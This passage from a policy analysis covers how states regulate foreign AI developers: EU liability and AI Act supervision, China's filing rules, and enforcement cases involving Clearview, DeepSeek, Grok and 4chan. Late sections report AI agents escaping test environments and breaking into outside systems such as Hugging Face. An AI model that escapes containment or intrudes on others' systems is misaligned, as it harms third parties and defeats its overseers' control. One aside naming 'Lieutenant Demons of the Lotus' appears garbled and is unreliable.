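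If courts agree, a law firm in Dublin that keeps a developer's documents could have to compensate a patient in Munich even if the firm did nothing wrong. Representatives would then have a reason to demand insurance, a promise of reimbursement or a proper look at the test results before accepting the job. Claimants have no representative to sue when the open-source exception covers the developer.

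The app store is a less likely target. Neither company is in the EU, so the store may be unable to name anyone there. But it is liable only if an average consumer would think that the store, or a business under its control, supplied the assistant, and app stores usually show the seller's name.

A cloud marketplace may be more exposed, because its European arm could be the importer of a component if it is the first to supply a foreign model in Europe. The marketplace could argue that the developer made the sale, and Anthropic's accounts would support this because they treat Anthropic as the seller.

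The directive also helps the woman with evidence. Once her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. A defendant has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. An app store has no test records, but an Article 54 representative holds the documentation on how the developer tested the model, so suing the representative could bring some of it into court, subject to protection for trade secrets.

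### China's rules for apps

China's rules apply before any harm occurs. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), usually called the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, wherever the model comes from. Companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there are exempt.

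The law firm Han Kun (2023) advised at the time that a company can count as a provider even if it only calls someone else's model through an API or wraps another company's product in its own. A company that sells only to businesses may still count, because a customer may use the product to serve the public, for example in a customer-service chatbot. A company that labels its product a test version may also count if enough people use it.

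In China, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a safety assessment and file the service with the authorities. Provincial offices pass these filings to the national regulator. An app that directly calls a model already on file needs only a lighter registration, as the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* explains. Local offices handle this registration. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing and 481 apps or functions had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert.

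An app built on an unfiled foreign model cannot use the lighter route. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee went further and told providers that build on another company's model to use a filed one. AppInChina, which has an interest in selling help with the process, advises foreign businesses in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* to build their Chinese apps around a model already on file.

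China's rules in practice close public apps to foreign models, without an outright ban. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) notes that the Interim Measures do not expressly forbid people in China to use foreign services. But under Article 20, the regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules, and PwC understands these measures to include blocking it.

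If the woman lived in China, the software firm in B could not count on reaching her from abroad, and a Chinese firm would have trouble lawfully offering her an assistant built on A's model. She would probably be using a Chinese model, so the developer in A would not be involved. The Interim Measures would not apply to a Chinese company that used A's model only for its own staff.

### What the local party can change

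None of these local parties can carry out a test that the developer skipped. A representative can resign, an importer can pay damages or stop selling, and a Chinese app maker can switch models, but the developer still decides how to test its next model. The Chinese rules come closest to changing that decision, because a developer that wants app makers as customers must first get its model through the safety assessment. But the assessment concentrates on prohibited content, and American developers have mostly stayed out of the market instead of filing.

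The usual reply is that the local party can recover the cost from companies further up the supply chain. Under the product liability directive, a business that has compensated an injured person can claim against the others who are liable, but it cannot use a contract to limit what it owes that person. The prospect of paying gives the business and its insurer another reason to demand the warranties and audit clauses that European customers already ask of their suppliers.

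This works only if the local party has something the developer needs. Small software firms seldom do, and the developer's standard terms commonly cap what it will pay. The directive expressly allows only software makers that are small enterprises to get a waiver of such claims from the businesses that build in their software. It leaves claims between larger businesses to national law, so it is unclear whether a frontier developer's cap would be enforceable. An app store may have no contract with the developer.

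Cloud marketplaces are in a much better position, since developers depend on them for sales. A marketplace could refuse to list a model without evidence of testing. If it had to compensate the woman, it might also avoid having to sue the developer abroad, because it collects customers' payments for the developer and could try to deduct the compensation before passing on the rest.

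## Enforcing against a developer with no local presence

A cloud marketplace that owes the developer money is useful to a claimant, but a state may have no such intermediary within reach. If the developer in A keeps its staff, servers and bank accounts at home and has never appointed a representative in C, even if C's law requires one, C's regulator can still fine it. The regulator then needs a way to collect the fine or, better, to get the developer to change what it does.

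### What a state can do on its own territory

C can order local intermediaries, such as an app store to remove the developer's app, a cloud host to stop running its model, a bank to hold back payments and internet providers to block its website. In some countries a ministry can order the blocking by itself. In Britain it takes a court order. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to deal with illegal content and keep children away from pornography, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, can apply for a blocking order only while a service is still breaking the Act. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) explains that an unpaid fine is not enough to apply for one.

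Blocking works best against a developer that runs its own chatbot. It has little effect on a developer that supplies its model through an API, because the injured woman's phone never contacts that developer. C would have to block the software firm's assistant instead. The firm might then switch to another model, and the developer would lose one customer's sales in C.

A government can also bar its own employees from using a model, as Australia and Taiwan did with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025. This requires no jurisdiction over the developer, because the government is only choosing its own software. The developer loses some sales and perhaps some reputation.

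Individuals who travel are easier to reach than companies. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024, as part of an inquiry into crimes committed through the service. A month later Telegram announced that it would give the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Turkey had arrested Lieutenant Demons of the Lotus in much the same way, after he arrived in the country. But prosecutors can only charge individuals with crimes, and approving a model after little testing is usually not a crime.

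The remaining option is to ask a court or regulator in A for help.

### Why courts do not collect another state's fines

Courts often enforce a foreign judgment that orders one person to compensate another, but they generally refuse to collect a foreign state's fines or taxes. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court distinguished penalties from compensation by asking whether the law's purpose was to punish a wrong against the public. A creditor of a New York company had won a judgment there against a director who had falsely certified that shareholders had paid for all its shares. Maryland's courts refused to enforce the judgment because they considered it a penalty. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the money compensated a private creditor for a loss on the company's debt.

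One reason for the rule is that collecting a fine is an exercise of state power, so a court in A that sent bailiffs to collect C's fine would be using A's power to enforce C's policies. Another is that judges who enforced only some foreign penalties would have to decide which countries' laws deserved help, and they would rather leave that to diplomats. The drawback is that a company can earn money in a country and ignore its regulators. Governments can agree to waive the rule, and EU countries collect many of each other's fines, but neither the EU nor Britain has a general agreement of that kind with the United States.

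The injured woman is therefore better placed than her regulator. Most American states enforce foreign awards of compensation, under statutes that expressly exclude fines and taxes. The developer could still object that the foreign court had no jurisdiction over it, and an American judge would assess this partly by American standards. A developer that had sold only to a firm in B might let the foreign court rule against it by default, then argue at home that it had not targeted B. But if it lost that argument, it normally could not reopen the question of whether its model had harmed her.

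### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview, the American face-search company, is the longest-running test of what happens when regulators have only fines and orders to use. Britain's case against it is still in the courts, but four EU authorities have fined it:

| Authority | Fine | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | Delete Italians' data |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in Greece and delete it |
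| France, 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in France and delete it, or pay €100,000 a day |
| France, 2023 | €5.2 million | Penalty for not obeying the 2022 order |
| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million | Stop the violations, or pay up to €5.1 million more |

These fines total €95.7 million. Clearview told the French regulator that the regulator had no jurisdiction, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable". Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines* summarises a complaint by the Austrian privacy group noyb, which says Clearview had paid none of the fines by late 2025.

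The orders did not change how Clearview handles data either. Its database has roughly tripled since October 2022, to more than 60 billion images by its own count. Biometric Update reports that the data in Italy's case stayed on the company's servers. Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian authority's board, hoped that the US Federal Trade Commission would formally notify Clearview of the decision and that an American judge could then order it to cooperate. He also complained that he had no international convention to rely on. An American judge would be unlikely to enforce the fine because of the rule against collecting foreign penalties, but notification would remove one of the company's possible defences.

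The Dutch authority has considered making Clearview's directors personally liable, and noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria. Either could make European travel risky for the company's managers. In 2023 the Austrian regulator had only ordered Clearview to delete one complainant's data, without imposing a fine or general ban.

Clearview can hold out because it has no European revenue to lose. A lawsuit in its own country had more effect. In 2022 it settled a case that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under an Illinois law on biometric data, and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the United States. Clearview would have found an Illinois court's order much harder to ignore, because the court could have enforced it.

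### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

DeepSeek, unlike Clearview, had millions of users in the countries that objected to it. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, according to the Garante (2025). On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data at once and asked the government to block the app, according to Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns*.

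The app had already disappeared from the Italian versions of the Apple and Google stores, which stopped new downloads. Even after the order, DeepSeek did not accept that the GDPR applied to it. That position was weak because DeepSeek was offering a service to people in Italy.

DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. The privacy regulator there recommended that it suspend the app while it fixed its privacy practices, and DeepSeek agreed. The company "acknowledged that considerations for domestic privacy laws were somewhat lacking", the regulator said, according to Fortune (2025). The suspension began on 15 February and covered only new downloads. People who already had the app or used the website could keep using it, though the regulator advised them not to enter personal information.

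DeepSeek's app became available to download again in South Korea on 28 April. The company had accepted some of the regulator's recommendations and published a revised privacy policy in Korean, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Users could now refuse to have their data sent to companies in China and the United States, according to The Annapurna Express' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*. The regulator therefore got a foreign developer to change how it handled data in about ten weeks, without a fine.

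On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop transferring data to China, or make the transfers lawful. DeepSeek did not comply, so she turned to the intermediaries. On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). The notices went to the two companies' Irish subsidiaries.

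A notice of this kind requires a store to consider the complaint, but not to remove the app. A platform that ignores one can lose its protection from liability, but only if a careful company could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination. A pirated film might meet that standard, but specialists disagree about whether transferring data to China is lawful. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that the approach makes Apple and Google judges of complex privacy disputes and could leave an app illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. Neither store appears to have removed DeepSeek in Germany in response to the notice.

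All three authorities were data protection regulators, so they asked for changes in data handling, which their laws cover, and did not address the model's safety. In the same weeks, researchers at the American network company Cisco tested DeepSeek's R1 model with 50 harmful prompts and found that it refused none of them. Storing Italian users' conversations in Italy, with their consent, would not have changed R1's answers.

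### The Grok blocks

In January 2026 governments objected that users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X, were getting it to undress people in photographs. Many of the pictures were of women who had not consented, and some were of children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines did so within a week. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, and found that the measures they described in reply relied mainly on users reporting harmful images after the event.

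X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said that Grok would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would stop people generating such images where the law forbids them. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later in January, and Indonesia followed on 1 February, on condition that X kept to the measures it had promised.

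It is hard to say how much the three blocks contributed. Ofcom had opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one two days later, and the European Commission followed. California can reach xAI's offices and staff directly, and an American company has more to fear from its home state than from losing Malaysian users for two weeks. But the blocks came first and were the only measures that took effect immediately.

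The change went further than anything DeepSeek did because it affected what the system would produce, in part for users everywhere. But it restricted one feature, after the harm had happened. X announced no change in how xAI tests a model before release, and an outsider could not easily have checked one. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) records Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, telling British MPs in October that X "has changed". He also mentioned the difficulty of finding out what Grok had done: "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know".

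### Open weights

xAI could restrict Grok's image editing because the image model ran on its own servers. DeepSeek had released R1's parameters on 20 January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. By the end of that month, Microsoft and Amazon were both offering R1 on their clouds. The Italian order named two Chinese companies, so it did not affect these copies or the ones that people had downloaded to their own computers.

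A privacy regulator may accept that people can still run copies of R1 after DeepSeek's app is removed. If a hospital runs R1 on a server in Frankfurt, the patients' data need not go to China, and the regulator can deal with the hospital and the host. Removing the app would push people toward copies that solve the privacy problem.

If a state objects to what the model can do, acting against the app does little. To keep a dangerous open-weight model away from its residents, the state would have to act against each local host and repository, then block foreign hosts one at a time. It still could not remove copies on laptops, and a correction that DeepSeek made on its own servers would not change those copies. Software that undresses people in photographs existed long before Grok and often runs on open-weight image generators that nobody can now withdraw.

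Local hosts give the state some influence. A large cloud company has offices, customers and a reputation in C, and it can add filters or drop a model from its catalogue. But the host cannot test the model as it was before release or find out what the developer left out. A regulator that presses the big clouds too hard may also move some users to hosts in countries with no oversight.

### Resistance from the developer's home state

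A developer may also get help from its own government. The clearest court case so far concerns 4chan, an American message board with no staff or equipment abroad. According to the judgment excerpted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), Ofcom decided that the Online Safety Act covered 4chan because more than 7% of its 20 million monthly visitors were British and it promoted this audience to advertisers. In April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's written assessment of the risk from illegal content, and 4chan refused. Ofcom fined it £20,000 that October, plus £6,000 in daily penalties. In March 2026 it fined 4chan a further £520,000, mostly for not checking users' ages.

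In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington. They argued that Ofcom's demands violated their right to free speech, and that Ofcom had emailed the demands instead of using the treaty under which Britain and the United States help each other with investigations. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom is part of the British state, and a federal statute protects foreign governments from most American lawsuits. The statute has an exception for commercial activity, but he held that regulating websites is not commercial.

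4chan lost because it had tried to use the courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", Contreras wrote. He added that if Ofcom came to an American court to collect, 4chan could raise its defences there. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and they need not enforce foreign penalties, even constitutional ones. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) points out that he did not decide whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights. His remarks about collection were not necessary to his ruling, but they follow settled law, and an AI developer could rely on them too. Its free-speech defence might work against an order about a chatbot's answers, and the rule on penalties would apply to a fine imposed for any reason.

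Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told MPs in October that if foreign courts got in the way, there would be a point at which "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, treats this as an admission of failure in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, but her statement was narrower. He accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block the site, and says 4chan considers being blocked an acceptable consequence.

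Bills in both houses of Congress would go further than the existing rules. The GRANITE Act would forbid American courts to enforce any foreign judgment, fine or order based on a foreign censorship law, according to the R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026). For fines, this would mostly confirm what courts already do. The larger change is that Americans could sue the foreign regulator, which Contreras held they cannot do now. They could ask the court only to declare the demand unenforceable, not to award damages or seize the foreign state's property, according to Alexandersson's *GRANITE ACT* (2026). A European order about what a chatbot may say might count as censorship. An order to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks seems much less likely to count.

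The US government has also put pressure on European rules through trade and travel. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country. In July 2026 American lawmakers urged President Trump to investigate the DSA and the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms, under Section 301 of the Trade Act (Stanciuc 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). That section lets the president impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. Days later, after the Commission had fined Google €890 million, Trump announced an investigation and said he was considering a tariff (Ingham 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*).

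Such pressure can make European regulators or their governments reluctant to impose further fines, though it does not affect whether a fine is valid. European leaders had not backed down by late November, when they were considering a digital tax despite the risk of a fight with Trump, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which cites a Politico article. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July did not change the duties of model developers. The trade dispute has so far mainly concerned platforms and taxes, so it is a limited guide to how Washington would react if the EU fined an American developer over its safety tests.

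### The threat of losing a market

Ofcom's own figures look like a strong argument against fining foreign companies. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports that by October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines worth over £7 million on 11 providers under the Act. Only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000, or less than 2% of the amount imposed. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four of the other nine providers had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing.

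But the payments are a poor measure of compliance. Griffiths points out that most of the early cases concerned small sites abroad that had little to lose, and he expects larger companies to be more likely to pay. Some small sites also made changes without paying first. A pornography site introduced age checks before Ofcom fined it £730,000 in September, according to Ofcom (2026). By Byrne's own count, Ofcom has sent demands to about 200 American platforms and only four refused, all of them his clients. The others may not have done everything Ofcom wanted, but most evidently preferred to deal with the regulator.

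AI developers with many users have behaved more like those platforms than like 4chan. OpenAI had no office in the EU when the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023. It closed ChatGPT in Italy and reopened it four weeks later with an age check at sign-up, fuller privacy notices and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The Garante obtained these changes, which concerned data handling and one feature, without having to collect a fine. It fined OpenAI €15 million only in December 2024.

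X's dispute with Brazil shows that a large company may comply with a country's orders even after closing its office there. X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 rather than obey orders to remove user accounts. A Supreme Court judge had the network blocked and took money from the Brazilian bank accounts of both X and Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company. X then removed the user accounts, named a legal representative and paid its fines, and service resumed in October. Brazil collected the money, but it needed a related company with funds in the country, and many AI developers have no such company.

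Alexandersson observes that American legislation such as the GRANITE Act would not stop platforms from adjusting their global rules to keep the European market. Most large platforms also have subsidiaries in the EU, often in Ireland, and EU authorities can enforce decisions against those subsidiaries without going to an American court.

The threat of blocking works best if the regulator can see whether the company has given in. Ofcom can open a website and look for an age check, and Malaysian officials could ask Grok for a picture. A promise to test the next model more thoroughly is much harder to check from outside, so a developer under threat has reason to offer the visible changes first. The threat also weakens as a country's businesses come to depend on a model. Indonesia could block an image-making chatbot without much harm to its economy, but a government whose hospitals and software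 firms all build on one foreign API would disrupt them by blocking it.

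## EU supervision of safety work done outside Europe

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand a developer's safety records and access to the model itself, wherever the developer keeps them. With these powers, the Commission can learn more about how a developer tests its models than it could by threatening to block the service. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their safety work in the United States, so the Commission's dealings with them are the most direct test yet of how far one jurisdiction can supervise safety practices in another.

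### What Article 55 requires

The safety duties are in Article 55 of the Act, which applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The provider of such a model must:

1. evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
2. assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, including risks that come from developing the model
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
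4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The article does not limit these duties to work done in Europe. Once a model is on the EU market, its developer must meet them even if it does its testing and security work in California or Shanghai.

Systemic risk is narrower than danger to a user. The Commission's enforcement announcement, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A wrong dose of medicine for one patient does not fit easily under any of these. Article 55 would therefore probably not have required the developer in A to run the test that might have spared the woman in Germany.

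Her stay in hospital could still be a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes serious harm to a person's health. The developer would then have to report it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report must include the chain of events, the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any failure of the developer's safeguards. The AI Office could learn a good deal about what went wrong, even though it could not have required the test beforehand.

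### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025 supplies the detail. Under its safety chapter, a developer writes a framework for judging and limiting risks and sends the AI Office a report on each new model. The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents include five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

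By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and none of the big Chinese developers signed.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to obey Article 55. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, while Meta, which has not signed, has to persuade the AI Office that some other method is adequate. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports that the AI Office now expects non-signatories to comply with the Code's three chapters in another way. That expectation comes close to binding them to the Code.

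### Powers since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could only ask for cooperation. In May 2026 its officials were due to fly to San Francisco to learn more about Anthropic's Mythos model and to ask the company to make it available in the EU, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

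The Commission can now require developers to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.

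A developer that breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or disregards a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access to a model may include its source code, its trained parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, so that the developer cannot study the test.

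No privacy regulator had comparable access to DeepSeek. The power also stays within the territorial limit from the *Lotus* case, because the Commission orders the developer to provide access rather than sending officials to a data centre in Iowa. If the developer refuses, the Commission imposes a fine or acts against the model in Europe. In a cartel investigation the Commission can search a company's European offices, but the Act gives it no such power over developers of general-purpose models, so it has to rely on what they hand over under threat of a penalty.

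Before fining a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. If it finds an apparent breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it can order interim measures before it opens a case. These may include keeping the model off the market.

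The rule on interim measures and the Act's provision on withdrawal and recall allow the AI Office to restrict models from the European market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told MLex (2026) that it cannot do so and that fines are its strongest power. He added, more plausibly, that a restriction might not matter if the model remained available on the internet, as open weights would.

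### The first requests

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received the AI Office's first formal requests in August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name them, and said the Commission had not sent requests to some providers because it had been in close contact with them for months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission.

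The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Commission asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, and how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen said in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

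More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Virkkunen said these went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered earlier, informal questions. Some press reports apply the figure of 30 to all the requests, but probably fewer companies had to answer the safety questions.

A developer in San Francisco can answer these questions only by describing how it works in San Francisco, so the requests already concern safety practices abroad. But the AI Office needs some way to check whether a company's written answers are true. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build on the models. The office could also use its power to evaluate a model, but testing the finished model would reveal little about who can copy the parameters or how the company responded to an outside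 evaluator's warning.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. OpenAI's AI agents had entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations. The Commission began investigating both companies, which raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin, summarising the Euronews report, writes that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and then sent formal requests.

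The text of the Act gives the companies a good argument. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, so Article 55 may not regulate unreleased models at all. The Next Web notes that OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach chiefly to an internal research model that it never released.

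In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as "product legislation". The Act's main concepts, such as placing on the market, assume that someone supplies a product to someone else. Gori thinks that using the AI Office's powers on models not yet released "raises complex interpretive questions".

The testing exclusion does not apply to tests in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary trials outside the laboratory, meant to gather data on how a system performs for its intended purpose. Neither company appears to have meant to run such a trial, so a court would have to stretch the definition to include an agent's attack on a real company. It would be odd, though, for the Act to cover a planned trial but not an accidental one that did more harm.

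The Commission's best argument starts from Article 55, which requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development. According to the Act's preamble, systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can also arise before training ends. The Commission told Soares that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

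These provisions are easy to reconcile with the testing exclusion if the model later goes on sale in Europe. The developer would then have to show that it had assessed and limited the risks from the start, much as a cosmetics company has to show that its ingredients are safe before it sells them. The duty would cover past work in another country, but only as a condition of selling in the EU. On this reading, the Commission could not intervene while the tests were under way, and a developer that abandoned the model would never have to account for the tests.

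The Commission has also suggested a broader reading, telling MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Recital 97 gives this reading some support. It exempts developers that use their own model for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI would reply that a security test is purely internal. The Commission could answer that a company cannot responsibly sell a model without such tests, and that a break-in may expose other people's data.

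Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need an update if the exemption were as broad as some fear. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, thinks nobody can read the Act as leaving a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes.

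### Internal use that is not a test

Developers sometimes use unreleased models for purposes other than testing. A developer might use one in its legal or personnel department, or to help build the next model, and might never release it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments for and against applying the Act to models that a company makes available only internally. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

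Pistillo considers the question open but thinks the provisions on each side can be read together. The exemption in Article 2(6) covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, which would not include a model that also drafts the company's contracts. The testing exclusion also seems a less natural fit once employees rely on the model for daily work. These arguments are stronger for routine internal use than for the July incidents, which happened during tests.

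Much of Pistillo's argument for coverage relies on the Act's clauses about AI systems, which also apply to systems a company puts into service for its own use. A model, however, comes under the Act only if someone places it on the EU market.

For a foreign developer, where a model is used therefore matters as well as why. If only employees in San Francisco can open an unreleased model, it is hard to say that anyone has supplied it on the EU market, even if internal use can count as supply. The Commission has a better argument if the developer's staff in Dublin or Paris also use the model. The developer could avoid that argument by denying its European offices access to unreleased models, but this would not improve safety.

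Placing a model on the market requires a commercial supply, and a company that loses control of a model has not supplied it to anyone. MLex nonetheless reports a worry that a model could place itself on the market by escaping. Gori compares the problem with the EU's product liability rules, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether it should be enough for an AI developer to say that it did not want the incident, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent it.

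*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked whether the breaches had hit any organisations in the EU. Under an effects-based law such as South Korea's, a victim in the country could be enough to establish jurisdiction. The AI Act has no such rule for models, so a European victim would not bring an unreleased model within its scope. The existence of a European victim would still help the Commission show that the risk was significant for the EU, which is part of the definition of systemic risk.

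The Commission's position is strongest if one of the models involved was already on sale. That seems to have been the case at OpenAI, whose agents ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. An incident involving only unreleased models would be the clearest example of this gap.

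### What the Commission had obtained by December

Under the reporting duty, the AI Office has already received information about tests in the United States. OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face breach. After its agents took over a German website, OpenAI filed another report, which Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*.

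OpenAI filed no formal report on an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that the Act required one. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* treats the duty as less certain, because the Act is not entirely clear on how serious an incident has to be. The Next Web finds the same uncertainty in the German case, where nobody stole anything and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The Act sets no obvious reporting deadline when a model does something its developer never intended but causes none of the listed harms. This is an important omission for safety, since near misses are often the best warning a regulator gets.

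By 6 December the AI Office had received replies from both companies and was still assessing them, according to Stanciuc. She cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings and might open them in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. The Commission had announced no findings, fines or corrective measures. California, which has jurisdiction over OpenAI as its home state, had already sued the company over the Hugging Face attack in November.

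A formal case would face problems of timing as well as scope. Article 55 already applied in July, but the Act's provision on fines for model developers took effect only on 2 August. The companies could object that the Commission is punishing them for conduct that carried no such fine at the time. The Commission could answer that the fault was an inadequate risk assessment, which continued into August, rather than the break-in itself. Its procedural rules recognise continuing conduct, but only for counting the five-year limit.

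Even a successful case might have less effect than expected. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, regards market restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools, but told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut down one model and moved to another. He thinks regulators should spell out what they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has dealt with the safety problem. Such a requirement would directly regulate how a foreign company runs its tests. If the company had already put the model on the EU market, the Commission could plausibly request this as a measure to reduce risk. For an unreleased research model, the Commission would first have to establish that the Act applies.

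### Staff and expertise

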